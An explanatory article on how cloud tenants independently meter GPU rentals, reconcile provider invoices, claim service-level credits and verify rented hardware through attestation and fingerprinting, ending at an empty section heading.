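# Client-side metering of compute used on third-party cloud infrastructure

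## Why tenants meter their own cloud use, and what there is to measure

In client-side metering, a cloud customer measures the computing it receives and compares the result with its bill. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent out computers in their data centres over the internet, by the second, hour or month. The company that owns or operates the machines is the provider, and the customer who runs work on them is the tenant. AI developers often rent because large clusters are so expensive to build. They mostly rent servers with graphics processing units (GPUs), chips whose many small cores suit the matrix multiplications that neural networks depend on.

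Cloud providers usually sell GPU time by the GPU-hour, which is one GPU allocated to a tenant for one hour, whether or not it does any work. Suppose a company rents 256 servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, to train a language model for 30 days at an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour. It has 2,048 GPUs for 720 hours, or 1,474,560 GPU-hours, and its bill is $3,686,400. If the provider's count is 1% too high, the tenant overpays by about $37,000. The tenant can also use its metering records to work out how much computation went into the model, and some laws impose duties based on that amount.

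### The missing meter

Cloud providers measure their customers' usage themselves, as gas, water and electricity companies do. But *Consumer Side Resource Accounting in the Cloud* (Mihoob, Molina-Jimenez and Shrivastava, 2011) points out that a utility uses a meter on the customer's premises that the customer trusts. A householder can read the display, switch off everything in the house and see whether the count stops. A cloud tenant can't do this, because the provider's software records the usage in the provider's building and the tenant receives a total. *On the Feasibility of Bilaterally Agreed Accounting of Resource Consumption* (Molina-Jimenez, Cook and Shrivastava, 2009) describes this as provider-side accounting, in which the provider measures unilaterally and then presents the bill. Researchers have since designed meters that both sides could trust, but a tenant who wants to check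 its usage today mostly has to work from what it can observe inside the rented machine.

How much a tenant can measure depends on the kind of rental. In the classic arrangement, the provider runs a program called a hypervisor on each physical server. The hypervisor divides the server's processors, memory and storage among several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. Providers call a running virtual machine an instance. The tenant has administrator rights inside the instance, so it can install software, time its own programs, and log when the machine started and stopped. But it cannot see how the hypervisor allocates the physical hardware. The processors its operating system lists are virtual, and the hypervisor alone controls how much of a physical processor stands behind each one. In *Hardware-Assisted Secure Resource Accounting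 under a Vulnerable Hypervisor*, Jin, Seol and colleagues (2015) wrote that customers find processor time and memory hard to verify for this reason, since virtualization is meant to hide any gap between the physical and the virtual allocation.

A container is lighter than a virtual machine. It packages a program with the libraries it needs, and shares the core of the operating system (the kernel) with the other containers on the same machine. A tenant who rents only the container sees the container's processes and files, plus whatever readings the kernel provides. Whoever runs the kernel manages the underlying machine. But many tenants run their own containers on servers they have rented whole, and they can see both layers.

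Tenants get the fullest view when they rent bare-metal servers, because there is no hypervisor and they supply all the software, including the operating system. They can read the hardware's own counters and sensors, though the provider still controls the network, as Heim, Fist and colleagues note in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of how providers could help enforce rules on AI. The provider sees less, and the study rates two useful measurements as difficult for it to collect on bare-metal services: how busy the GPU's cores are, and the chip's running counts of the operations it has executed. Large AI jobs usually have their servers to themselves even where there is a hypervisor, so tenants running them have less reason to worry about strangers on the same machine.

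The cloud provider knows which servers it assigned to a tenant, for how long, how much power they drew and how much traffic passed between them. It does not normally inspect the tenant's code or data. The tenant knows exactly what it ran, but has to infer most of what happens in the infrastructure beneath its software.

### From a reading to a charge

A bill is produced in three steps, and a tenant who confuses them can make mistakes when checking it. Metering collects the raw data, such as the time at which a machine started. Accounting turns the data into chargeable quantities by stated rules. Mihoob and colleagues give the example of 1.7 gigabytes of stored data, which one provider might count as 1 gigabyte and another as 2. Billing then puts a price on the quantities.

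The charge for time also depends on the provider's accounting rules. In 2011, Amazon counted every part-hour as a full hour, so a customer who ran a machine for 90 minutes owed for two hours, or 19 cents for a small Linux machine at the 9.5 cents an hour then charged. AWS now charges by the second with a one-minute minimum, so the same 90 minutes at the same hourly price would come to 14.25 cents. A tenant with perfect logs but outdated accounting rules will therefore miscalculate the bill. Mihoob and colleagues complained that most providers made these rules hard to extract because their documentation mixed them with metering and pricing details.

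Either the provider or the customer can take the readings. The Newcastle University group to which these three researchers belonged introduced a useful distinction in *A Case for Consumer–centric Resource Accounting Models* (2010) and repeated it the following year. An accounting model is weakly consumer-centric if the customer can query the provider, by program, for all the data needed to calculate the charges. It is strongly consumer-centric if the customer, or a third party it trusts, can collect all of that data independently.

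CoreWeave, a GPU cloud company, is a current example of the weak kind. CoreWeave's *Billing insights* explains that a tenant can see its measured usage, the usage excluded from the bill with the reason for each exclusion (such as a trial, a credit or compensation), and the billable remainder. The tenant can export the billable usage and, according to other CoreWeave documentation, query a running count of the active servers in its clusters. This lets the tenant catch a wrong price, a missing credit or an arithmetic error, but not a faulty meter. If CoreWeave's system logged a server that was never switched on, the exported data and the invoice would still agree.

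Strong accounting would reveal the phantom server, but it is possible only when the tenant can see every event that affects the charge. Mihoob and colleagues judged it "quite feasible" for basic storage and computing services, although in their experiments on Amazon's services they found at least one charge that depended on a moment the customer could not observe.

### What providers publish

How much of its own cloud use a tenant can meter depends partly on what the provider discloses. Heim and colleagues reported in 2024 that no major provider had published its exact procedures for allocating, measuring and invoicing usage, but reasoned that all of them must have internal systems that record it accurately.

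AWS publishes quite precise charging rules for EC2, its main compute service. *Amazon EC2 instance state changes* lists each state that a virtual machine passes through and whether AWS charges for it. Charging begins when the machine enters the "running" state and continues even if the machine sits idle and nobody connects to it. Charging ends when the machine begins to stop or shut down, but if the machine is hibernating (saving its memory to disk for later), AWS still charges while it stops. A tenant can also ask AWS to notify it of each change of state.

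AWS does not explain there how it times the change. The provider's own system declares that a machine is running, and a tenant can only estimate that moment from when the machine begins to respond. CoreWeave defines measured usage as "the raw metered consumption" but does not describe the meter. Neither document covers how often the system takes a reading or what it does when a reading is missing. These two providers have therefore published their accounting rules but not their metering methods. Other providers may publish more, and a large tenant can try to get the details written into its contract.

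### Hours, speeds and amounts of work

A tenant can check three things about a cloud bill: whether the provider allocated the machines for the time it charged, whether they were the machines it promised, and how much work they did. The tenant can check the time with start and stop records, and the type of machine with hardware tests. Measuring the work requires a different unit, because a GPU-hour only measures how long the tenant had the GPU.

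Computer scientists count this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers stored in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed. FLOP is comparable to kilowatt-hours on an electricity bill, and FLOP/s to kilowatts. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a paper on enforcing American export rules, uses FLOP to measure how much computing a customer has done over a period and FLOP/s to measure the customer's capacity at a given moment.

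Every chip has a peak rate, the highest FLOP/s it can reach on paper, and the figure depends on the number format. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion FLOP/s for the 16-bit numbers common in AI training, and at only about 67 trillion for ordinary 32-bit ones. No real program sustains the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. The share of the peak that a program does reach is its utilization. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* combines these quantities in one formula:

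FLOP = peak FLOP/s × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

At 16-bit precision, one H100 can perform at most 989 × 10¹² × 3,600, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁸, FLOP in an hour. At an assumed utilization of 40%, it performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸. The hypothetical 30-day rental of 2,048 GPUs has a maximum of about 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the invoice doesn't show how close the tenant came to it.

Because of that gap, Heim and colleagues distinguish theoretical from empirical estimates. A theoretical estimate multiplies the allocated hardware by its time and an assumed utilization, and requires only billing data. An empirical estimate uses hardware readings, such as core activity. Heim and colleagues point out that even the empirical estimate is an upper bound for any particular job, since it may include operations unrelated to that job.

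### Four ways for a bill to be wrong

When the tenant's record differs from the provider's, the reason matters as much as the size of the difference. Often the cause is an ambiguous billing rule. Providers advertise that they charge from when a machine "starts" until it "stops", but Jellinek, Zhai and colleagues (2014), in *A Day Late and a Dollar Short*, the first measurement study of cloud billing systems, found that either word could refer to any of several distinct moments in a machine's life, so both sides can be right by their own reading. Billing by the second has made these disagreements much less expensive, since a difference of a few seconds can no longer add a full hour to the bill.

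In an honest error, the rule is clear but the system fails to follow it. Jellinek and colleagues found a bug at the provider Rackspace that made one storage charge 36.3% too high, and also found Amazon charging for less network traffic than they had sent. Tenants seldom complain about undercharges, but a careful reconciliation, the line-by-line comparison of the two records, will find them too.

A provider can also under-deliver, billing the correct hours for a worse machine than the tenant is paying for. The machine may have an older chip than the contract specifies, a processor shared with other customers, or a network too slow to keep the GPUs busy. A tenant cannot detect any of this from start and stop times. Under-delivery does not imply dishonesty, since a failing part or an overloaded switch can cause it.

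There is little evidence that providers deliberately inflate bills, although academics have worried about this more than any other cause of overbilling. Jellinek and colleagues observed that earlier work on verifiable billing had started from the perception that providers might cheat, although nobody had yet checked whether ordinary bills contained even innocent mistakes. They then found both overcharges and undercharges, which are much more likely to come from bugs than from a scheme. Tenants would find it hard to tell the difference from an invoice, since 500 extra GPU-hours look the same whether a clock failed or somebody added them. It is therefore sensible to rule out innocent explanations before accusing a provider.

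### The tenant has interests too

The tenant's own meter is not neutral either. *VERICOUNT* (Tople, Park and colleagues, 2019), which presents a tamper-resistant meter for container-based programs, assumes that providers and clients both have an incentive to manipulate claims about usage. A client disputing an invoice would want reported usage to be low, as would a client subject to a limit on computing. Heim and colleagues warn that AI companies' self-reports may become less reliable as the incentives to obscure the results grow.

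Matching records from a provider and a tenant are stronger evidence for an invoice than for compliance with a limit. The provider gains from a higher invoice and the tenant from a lower one, so when their separate counts agree, there is good reason to believe them. Under a limit, both may prefer a lower count. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* considers a rule, not in force, that would cap how much computing foreign providers may sell to customers outside the United States. A provider near that cap would also have reason to report a low figure, so its agreement with the tenant would prove little. Where a developer owns its data centres, tenant and provider are in effect the same party, and Heim and colleagues raise the possibility of collusion.

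Accurate records can also mislead. A tenant can hardly alter a provider's log of which servers it rented and for how long, but it can split one training run across several providers, so that each has an accurate record of only a fraction of the work.

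## Rebuilding the bill from the tenant's own records

A tenant checks an invoice by drawing up a second one from its own records. The tenant writes down the provider's charging rules, logs the events those rules depend on, calculates the charge, and looks for the cause of any difference from the provider's figure. Most of the effort goes into writing down the rules, because they have to be exact enough for a program to follow.

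### The charging rules as a state machine

A state machine describes a system by the states it can be in and the events that move it between them. For a rented server, the tenant takes the states from the provider's documentation and notes which ones the provider charges for. AWS lists six states for a virtual machine on EC2: pending, running, stopping, stopped, shutting-down and terminated. A launch command puts the machine into "pending". AWS then moves it to "running", where charging begins, and a stop or terminate command moves it out of that state.

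The tenant's program then attaches an action to each move. When a machine enters "running", the program notes the time. When the machine leaves, the program works out how many seconds have passed, raises the figure to 60 if it is lower (the one-minute minimum), and adds it to a total. Rebooting triggers no action, since the machine stays in "running" and AWS keeps counting. Stopping and restarting does, because each start brings a new one-minute minimum. For one machine over a month, then:

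charge = hourly price ÷ 3,600 × sum over all sessions of max(60, seconds in "running")

Suppose a server with eight GPUs costs $20 an hour. A faulty script shuts it down after 20 seconds. The tenant starts it again and runs it for nine and a half hours, with a five-minute reboot in the middle. The first session counts as 60 seconds and the second as 34,200, including the reboot, so the charge is $190.33. Under the whole-hour rounding that Amazon used in 2011, the same use would have been billed as 11 hours, or $220.

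The log for this calculation should record the time of every command the tenant sends, the provider's reply, the machine's identifier and type, and each change of state that the provider reports. It should also record a heartbeat, a short message that each server sends at a fixed interval to a computer outside the provider's control. All the clocks should keep Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) to avoid needless differences between the tenant's and provider's records.

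Charging usually begins after the launch command and before the machine's first heartbeat. If that gap is one minute on each of the 256 servers in the example run, the uncertainty is 34 GPU-hours, or about $85 in a bill of $3,686,400. A tenant that rents servers for a month can ignore it, but it matters to one that starts thousands of five-minute test jobs, because the uncertain minute may be a fifth of each job.

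### The 2011 experiments on Amazon's bills

Mihoob and colleagues used this method in 2011 on two Amazon services, EC2 and the storage service S3. Amazon had not described the states of an EC2 machine well, so the researchers pieced together a state machine from several documents. According to those documents, Amazon charged from when a customer launched a machine until they terminated it.

To test this, the researchers launched machines and terminated them after different lengths of time, some as soon as they reached "running". They recorded when they sent each command and when the machine reached each state, and compared these times with Amazon's usage report. The instance hour began when the machine entered "running", not at the launch command as the documentation stated. If a machine took five minutes to start and then ran for 57, a customer following the documentation would count 62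 minutes and expect to pay for two hours, but Amazon would charge for one.

The real rule was cheaper for customers but harder for them to check. Under the documented rule, the timing of charges depended only on the customer's own commands and the passing of each hour, which anyone can track. Under the real rule, it depended on a change whose timing Amazon's system controlled. The researchers also couldn't establish how Amazon billed for machines that failed. The documents didn't make clear, for example, whether the last 15 minutes would count as a full hour if a machine crashed after two hours and 15 minutes.

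Storage was harder. Amazon charged for S3 by the byte-hour, one byte stored for one hour, so a customer had to know how many bytes Amazon counted and for how long. The researchers worked out how Amazon counted bytes by uploading files with different names, contents and labels into empty folders. Amazon counted every byte of the contents, added the lengths of the file and folder names, and ignored labels the customer had attached. A customer could reproduce this count exactly.

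Amazon stated that it checked each customer's storage at least twice a day. The usage reports suggested that it checked only once, at a random time, and applied the result to all 24 hours of that day. In the researchers' example, a customer storing 6 gigabytes deletes 3 on 30 March and uploads 4 on 31 March. If Amazon measures before the deletion and after the upload, it records 6 and 7 gigabytes. If the customer measures after the deletion and before the upload, it records 3 on both days.

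| | 30 March | 31 March | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's reading | 6 GB × 24 hours | 7 GB × 24 hours | 312 GB-hours |
| Customer's reading | 3 GB × 24 hours | 3 GB × 24 hours | 144 GB-hours |

Each reading is correct for the moment it was taken, yet Amazon's total is more than double the customer's. The researchers suggested that Amazon publish the time of each reading the next day. Customers who knew the time in advance could delete their files just before the reading and put them back afterwards. Even with the exact time, small differences would remain because uploads take time. If Amazon counts only completed uploads, a customer who counts each upload from when it starts will sometimes include a file that was still uploading when Amazon took its reading.

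The researchers sorted the causes of disagreement into three classes:

- Incomplete or ambiguous rules. Amazon did not explain how it measured the size of a network message, for instance. Experiments showed that for one type of request it counted only the file, and for another the whole message.
- Unobservable events. The customer cannot see something that affects the charge, such as the moment of a storage reading.
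- Different measuring methods. The provider presumably looks at the space a customer's files take up, while the customer adds up its uploads and subtracts its deletions.

A provider can prevent some mismatches between its bill and the customer's records by writing complete billing rules and basing charges only on events that customers can see. Differences in method will always produce small gaps, which the customer can usually explain by going through the provider's detailed usage data. Any gap that remains unexplained points to a mistake by one side.

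### How providers charge in 2026

The billing rules for ordinary cloud servers have since become much easier to write down. AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 per second billing* (2017) ended the instance hour for Linux machines, although AWS still rounds part-hours up for those running SUSE. The company also now publishes the table of states that the Newcastle researchers had to reconstruct.

Providers charge for different machine states, so a state machine written for one provider will miscalculate the bill for another. By AWS's description, a machine boots during the "pending" state, which is free. In Google Cloud's *Compute Engine instance lifecycle*, booting is part of the "running" state, which Google charges for. If 256 eight-GPU servers at $2.50 per GPU-hour took ten minutes to boot, Google's approach would add about $850 to the bill. Google also charges during a graceful shutdown, an optional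 period in which the machine finishes its tasks, and continues to charge for the memory of a suspended machine.

Smaller providers vary even more. According to Vultr's *How am I billed for my servers*, the company charges by the hour from when it deploys a server until the customer destroys it, even while the server is switched off. Hugging Face, which runs short jobs on rented hardware, charges by the minute, including startup time.

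For a GPU cluster, how the provider bills failed machines matters most, since large clusters have failures all the time. Desai's *FAQ*, an April 2026 help article for customers of the GPU cloud company Crusoe, lists "running" as the only state that costs money. Crusoe stops charging as soon as a machine moves to "error" or "crashed". Google also does not charge while it repairs a machine, but its availability guarantee does not cover the machine during that time, according to *Compute Engine インスタンスのライフサイクル*, a Japanese version of Google Cloud's page on machine states.

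These rules protect the tenant only if the provider's system detects the failure. AWS advises a customer whose machine fails a status check to stop it and start it again, which usually moves it to a different physical computer. Until the customer does so, the machine remains in the "running" state, which AWS's table lists as billed, so a frozen server costs as much as a healthy one. A gap in the tenant's heartbeat may be the first sign of trouble.

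Reserved clusters work differently, because the tenant pays for a block of time whether or not it uses it. AWS sells short reservations of GPU servers called Capacity Blocks. Each block can include up to 64 servers, and a customer can hold up to 256 in total. Customers cannot cancel them, according to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*. AWS charges the whole price at booking, according to its *Capacity Blocks pricing and billing*, and later bills list used and unused time on separate lines at no further charge, apart from a fee for some operating systems. The reservation's identifier appears on both the initial fee and the later usage lines, so the tenant can match them even if they fall in different months.

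With a reservation, the tenant checks that it received the number of servers it booked for the period it booked them, because start and stop times no longer determine the price. AWS begins shutting down the servers at 11:00 UTC on the last day, half an hour before the block ends, so a log of actual use will always be a little shorter than the reservation.

### Matching the log with the invoice

The tenant should compare the two records by machine and by day before it looks at the totals, since an overcharge on one server can cancel an undercharge on another. Both records must start the day at the same time. CoreWeave's billing day runs from 5 pm to 5 pm in US Eastern time. If the example cluster started at midnight UTC in summer, its first billing day would hold 21 hours of use, or 43,008 GPU-hours, while a log cut at midnight UTC would show 49,152. Hourly figures can differ from the log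 even when the total is right. In an older help article, AWS explained that when a customer stops and restarts a machine, its system charges extra units in that hour and fewer in the hour the machine terminates.

The unit also matters because CoreWeave counts instance-hours, meaning hours of a whole server, so a 30-day rental of 256 eight-GPU servers appears as 184,320 instance-hours rather than 1,474,560 GPU-hours. CoreWeave's *Cost and usage monitoring* describes how customers can estimate a bill before it closes by counting the running servers every 30 seconds, adding up the counts, dividing by 120 and multiplying by the hourly price. The example uses CoreWeave's own count, but a tenant can apply the same arithmetic to its own heartbeats. If each of the 256 servers sends a heartbeat every 30 seconds for 30 days, the tenant should receive 22,118,400, and every 120 missing heartbeats represent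 one lost server-hour.

Customers who wanted to compare records from several providers used to have to learn several formats. The FinOps Foundation, a Linux Foundation project for people who manage cloud spending, has tried to fix this with a common format called FOCUS (FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification). According to DBTA's *The FinOps Foundation Unifies Format for Cloud Billing Data*, version 1.2 added an invoice number column so that customers can link each row of usage to the invoice that charges for it.

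Usage rows still did not always add up to the invoice, because an invoice may also contain taxes, corrections and prepaid commitments. *Introducing FOCUS 1.4* (Alpay and Cowsert, 2026) describes two new datasets for this problem, one covering the lines of the invoice and the other covering the billing periods. The new version, which the project ratified in June 2026, also has rules for how providers report corrections. Those rules are useful in a dispute, because a tenant that downloads its usage on the first of the month may be comparing its log with figures the provider has since changed.

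Adoption lags behind the specification. When the foundation launched version 1.3 in December 2025, AWS had just made its FOCUS 1.2 export generally available, according to the Linux Foundation's *FinOps Foundation Launches FOCUS 1.3 to Deepen Cloud and SaaS Billing Transparency* (2025). CoreWeave offers a FOCUS export as a public preview. A common format can't reveal a faulty meter, however widely providers adopt it.

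Researchers have found billing errors at large providers through comparisons of this kind. Mihoob and colleagues found that Amazon departed from its own documentation on EC2, to customers' benefit, and apparently on how often it measured storage. Jellinek, Zhai and colleagues compared their own measurements with the providers' figures and found that Rackspace overcharged for storage and that Amazon left some network traffic uncounted. These studies are more than ten years old and none of them looked at GPU clusters, so they are a poor guide to how often a modern GPU bill is wrong. They do suggest checking rules that can be read in several ways and quantities that the provider samples instead of counting continuously. Sampling is still in use, and CoreWeave, for example, guarantees only hourly updates to its figure for stored data.

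### Claiming for time the provider did not deliver

A tenant can be billed correctly under every charging rule for hours in which the servers were useless. For those hours, the tenant depends on the service-level agreement, the part of the contract in which the provider promises a level of availability and sets out what the tenant gets if it falls short. The remedy is usually a credit against future bills, which the tenant has to request and support with evidence.

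CoreWeave's *Terms of Service*, last modified in June 2022, require a customer to notify technical support within ten days of becoming eligible for a credit. The customer must also send server logs showing the connection errors with their dates and times, or it forfeits the credit. CoreWeave decides any dispute in good faith from its own logs, which the customer may ask to audit. Credits cannot exceed half of the month's charge for the service.

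These terms also define downtime narrowly, as loss of the outside network connection or of access to the server's disks for at least one minute. A dead GPU in a server that still responds over the network would not seem to count as downtime. CoreWeave also excludes maintenance announced in advance and faults in the customer's own software.

The *Amazon Compute Service Level Agreement* allows more time: AWS must receive the claim by the end of the second billing cycle after the incident. For a region-wide outage, the customer has to supply the dates and times, the identifiers of the affected machines, and request logs that document the errors.

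NVIDIA, which rents out clusters of its own eight-GPU servers under the name DGX Cloud, gives customers two months from the start of an incident to file a claim. They must describe what happened, when it began, how long it lasted, what they were trying to do and how they tried to fix the problem. NVIDIA promises to deliver 95% of committed server-hours each calendar month, but it ignores gaps shorter than 60 minutes, all maintenance (planned or not), and any shortfall that no customer reported as having an effect. If it accepts a claim, the customer receives a credit for the length of the interruption, rounded up to the nearest day, and can spend it only on a future DGX Cloud order.

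CoreWeave's standard terms give no credit for announced maintenance, but large customers can negotiate better terms. CoreWeave and OpenAI signed a contract for bare-metal servers in May 2025. Under CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement*, OpenAI owes nothing for services that CoreWeave fails to perform during agreed maintenance or an event outside either company's control.

### The missing 3%

Suppose the provider's invoice for the example run charges the full 1,474,560 GPU-hours, and the tenant's log shows servers failed or unreachable for 3% of them. That is 44,237 GPU-hours, or about $110,600, equivalent to losing nearly eight of the 256 servers for the whole month. The log alone does not entitle the tenant to the money, which also depends on the provider's records for the same hours, why the servers were down, and the contract.

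The tenant should begin with the provider's history of each server's states. If the provider charges only for running machines, as Crusoe does, and its history shows a server in "error" during billed hours, the provider has broken its own rule. The tenant can then ask for a full correction without invoking the service-level agreement. If the history shows the server as "running" throughout, the charge follows the provider's rule, and the tenant can only claim a credit under that agreement.

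The claim would probably fail under NVIDIA's terms. A tenant that lost 3% of its hours still received 97%, and NVIDIA promises only 95%. The example cluster could lose up to 73,728 GPU-hours, worth $184,320, in a calendar month before NVIDIA owed any credit.

The result can depend on which calendar month the failures fall in, though. Suppose the 30 days begin on 21 June and all the failures happen before the end of the month, while engineers are still replacing bad parts. June then contains ten days of the rental, or 491,520 committed GPU-hours, and the same 44,237 lost hours are 9% of them. NVIDIA has delivered 91% in June and missed its target. But if half of the lost time came in gaps of less than an hour, the loss that counts is 4.5%, and the tenant again gets nothing. To settle this, the tenant needs a log of when every gap started and ended, because a monthly percentage doesn't show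 how long each gap lasted.

The tenant also has to show that the provider caused the outage, since a server can drop off the network because of the tenant's own firewall or a crashed program. It helps to send heartbeats to two separate places, such as another server in the cluster and a computer elsewhere on the internet. If only the other server in the cluster receives them, the sending server is running and the fault lies on the route to the outside computer. For a broken GPU, the best evidence is a diagnostic report taken before the server becomes unreachable. Crusoe asks customers for an NVIDIA bug report made while they can still reach the server.

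| What the records show | What the tenant can ask for |
|---|---|
| The provider's history has the server in a free state, but the invoice charges for it | Full correction of the bill |
| The history has the server running, and independent heartbeats stopped | A credit, if the gap is long enough and the monthly loss passes the contract's threshold |
| The server answered, but diagnostics found a failed GPU | A credit only if the contract counts this as downtime |
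| The provider announced maintenance for those hours | Usually nothing, unless the contract cancels the fee |
| The tenant's own software or network settings failed | Nothing |

Most real cases will be a mixture. If 14,237 of the lost GPU-hours fall in the top row of the table, 20,000 fall in the second, and 10,000 are the tenant's own fault, the tenant has a strong claim to about $35,600, a possible credit of up to $50,000, and no case for the remaining $25,000. Hours when the servers were healthy but the training program made no progress are a separate loss, and the provider owes nothing for them.

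A tenant that waits for the invoice may be too late to make a claim, because CoreWeave bills for most services after the month has ended. If the ten-day claim period runs from the outage, a claim for a failure on the third of the month lapses by the thirteenth. The tenant also cannot safely withhold the disputed amount, because both CoreWeave's standard terms and its contract with OpenAI forbid customers to withhold or offset what they owe. CoreWeave may cut off OpenAI's service only over fees that OpenAI does not dispute in good faith, but the standard terms let it suspend a customer for any non-payment. An ordinary tenant will therefore normally have to pay the full $3,686,400 first and dispute the 3% afterwards.

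## Checking that the rented hardware is what was sold

A provider can bill for exactly the time in the tenant's log and still charge H100 prices for a different chip. To identify the chip, a tenant can read the name that the GPU's driver reports, check how the chip rounds numbers, time its memory, or request a signed statement of its identity. This list runs from the easiest check to the strongest, but the signed statement takes only about half a minute where the machine supports it, so it should come straight after the driver check. Many rented GPUs can't produce one, so their tenants have to rely on rounding and timing.

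Fake GPUs do turn up, at least on marketplaces where anyone can offer a machine. In April 2024, attackers tried to connect about 1.8 million of them to io.net, which lets owners rent out their GPUs, according to its chief executive in The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. Some reportedly used virtualized GPUs that others were selling (Protos, *Solana project CEO says 'sybil attackers' gamed metric hoping for airdrop*). The attackers wanted io.net's reward tokens, not rent from customers. At a large provider, the wrong chip is more likely to result from a misconfigured server than from fraud.

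### What the driver reports

NVIDIA's command-line tool, nvidia-smi, lists the model, memory size, serial number and unique identifier of every GPU in a server. It gets this data from the driver, the software through which the operating system controls the GPU. On the example cluster, it should list 2,048 H100s, each with a different identifier. The tenant should save this list with its start and stop log, because an identifier that changes during the rental means the provider has replaced a GPU or moved the job. If two servers report the same identifier, some software is probably fabricating the data.

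This check finds honest mistakes, such as the wrong machine type or a server that came up with seven GPUs. It won't catch a host that wants to deceive, because the answer passes through software that the host may control. A container usually relies on the host's driver, which the host can replace with one that reports any card as an H100. In a virtual machine, the tenant installs its own driver, but the hypervisor sits between that driver and the chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025), a security analysis of the H100, explains that in normal operation the host's administrators can freely read and change the registers that hold the GPU's settings. A bare-metal server has no hypervisor, but the provider has had physical access to the card and could have tampered with its firmware.

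### A signature from the chip

Attestation replaces the driver's word with a digital signature. The signer holds a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check what it signed. Gu and colleagues traced how this works on an H100:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a private key into the chip's fuses. Each chip has its own, and only the GPU's security processor can read it. NVIDIA also issues a certificate that vouches for the matching public key.
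2. When the GPU starts, it mixes its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to make a second key, which it uses to sign reports.
3. The tenant's checking program sends a challenge, a random number known as a nonce. The GPU puts the nonce into a report and signs it. The report also holds 64 records, each with a hash of some part of the firmware or configuration. A hash is a short digest that changes if anything in the original does.
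4. The program follows the chain of certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, since a compromised driver could supply a false one, and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any certificate in the chain.
5. The program checks the signature and compares the hashes with the reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that driver and firmware.

A reply recorded earlier fails because it contains the wrong nonce. A cheaper card sold as an H100 fails because it holds no key that NVIDIA has certified for that model. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* explains that the tenant can run the comparison itself or use NVIDIA's online service. Either way, the tenant relies on NVIDIA's keys and reference values. *Confidential Compute Attestation*, io.net's guide for its customers, says the check takes about 30 seconds after a short installation and recommends repeating it daily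 and after every reboot. The guide also promises that nobody can falsify the result, which is true only while the key stays inside the chip.

NVIDIA built this procedure for its confidential-computing mode, a trusted execution environment in which the host cannot read the GPU's protected memory. NVIDIA introduced the mode with the H100 generation, and it requires a similar protected mode on the server's main processor. Gu and colleagues could test only one GPU at a time because their eight-GPU server did not yet support the mode across multiple GPUs. On the newer Blackwell chips, the mode also encrypts the links between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

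A GPU's report alone does not show which computer the GPU sits in. A dishonest host might forward the challenge to a genuine H100 in another building. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a marketplace that addresses this by including the GPU's report in a statement signed by the server's processor, so one signature covers both. If any part of the check fails, the marketplace takes the machine offline.

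A successful attestation confirms the make and model, the individual chip, the firmware and driver versions, and whether debugging features are switched on. The latest version of NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 entries per GPU, none of which records hours, utilization or operations, so a GPU that sat idle all month produces the same result as one that trained a model for 30 days. Attestation also doesn't cover the chip's speed or location or, according to io.net's guide, the security of the host's operating system or the isolation of the network.

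### Rounding and the GPU model

Without attestation, a tenant can still learn a good deal about the hardware from how it rounds numbers. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change its answer. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still leaves 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. GPU software splits large matrix multiplications differently on different chips, so the last digits of the results differ. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that these differences compound over the billions of operations in a language model, until even a short question can get different answers on different systems.

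*Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines* (2021) told processor generations apart by comparing the outputs of identical neural networks on nine machines. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) identified GPUs by running a fixed series of neural-network layers and hashing the rounding errors. The goal was to make AI models that would run only on approved chips. The hash was the same for GPUs of the same model running the same software version, and changed if either differed.

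A tenant can therefore compute the hash on an H100 it trusts, perhaps from another provider, and compare it with the hash from every rented GPU running exactly the same software. Without a trusted chip, the tenant can still compare the rented GPUs with each other. If 2,040 GPUs produce the same hash and the eight in one server don't, that server has a different chip or a different software library.

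Rounding cannot identify an individual chip, because it follows from the design and the software, which every H100 with the same installation shares. If the provider swaps one H100 for another, or passes the calculation to an H100 elsewhere, the hash stays the same. (*Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2024) uses the same effect to infer what hardware runs a hosted model.)

### Timing the chip

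To recognize a particular chip, a tenant has to look for small physical differences left by manufacturing, which are easier to find on some designs than others. *DRAWNAPART* (2022), an early study of fingerprinting graphics processors, identified the right device 93.5% of the time in one generation, compared with 10% for guessing, but only 32.7% of the time in the next, compared with 4% for guessing.

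Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tested a way to tell individual GPUs apart on 24 H200s rented through the marketplace vast.ai. They wanted an alternative to attestation keys, which an attacker with physical access to the chip might extract. Their program makes the GPU's processing units race to add one to a shared counter and records the order in which they do so, which differs from chip to chip. A random number supplied at the start changes the delays, so a cheat can't replay an old answer.

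Each GPU ran the program ten times with each of two starting numbers, at about 2.9 seconds a run. Eight runs served as the registered fingerprint and two as the test. A single test run matched the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and the better of the two matched it every time.

For the example cluster, a 98.8% success rate would mean about 25 wrong matches among 2,048 GPUs, and probably more, since each chip would have many more possible lookalikes than in a group of 24. Tee and Happel have not tested whether the fingerprint survives months of use, temperature changes or a power cycle. The tenant also has to register the chips itself on the first day, so it can detect a later swap but can't tell whether the original chips were the ones it paid for. When the provider replaces a broken server, the tenant has to register the eight new GPUs.

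### Topology certificates

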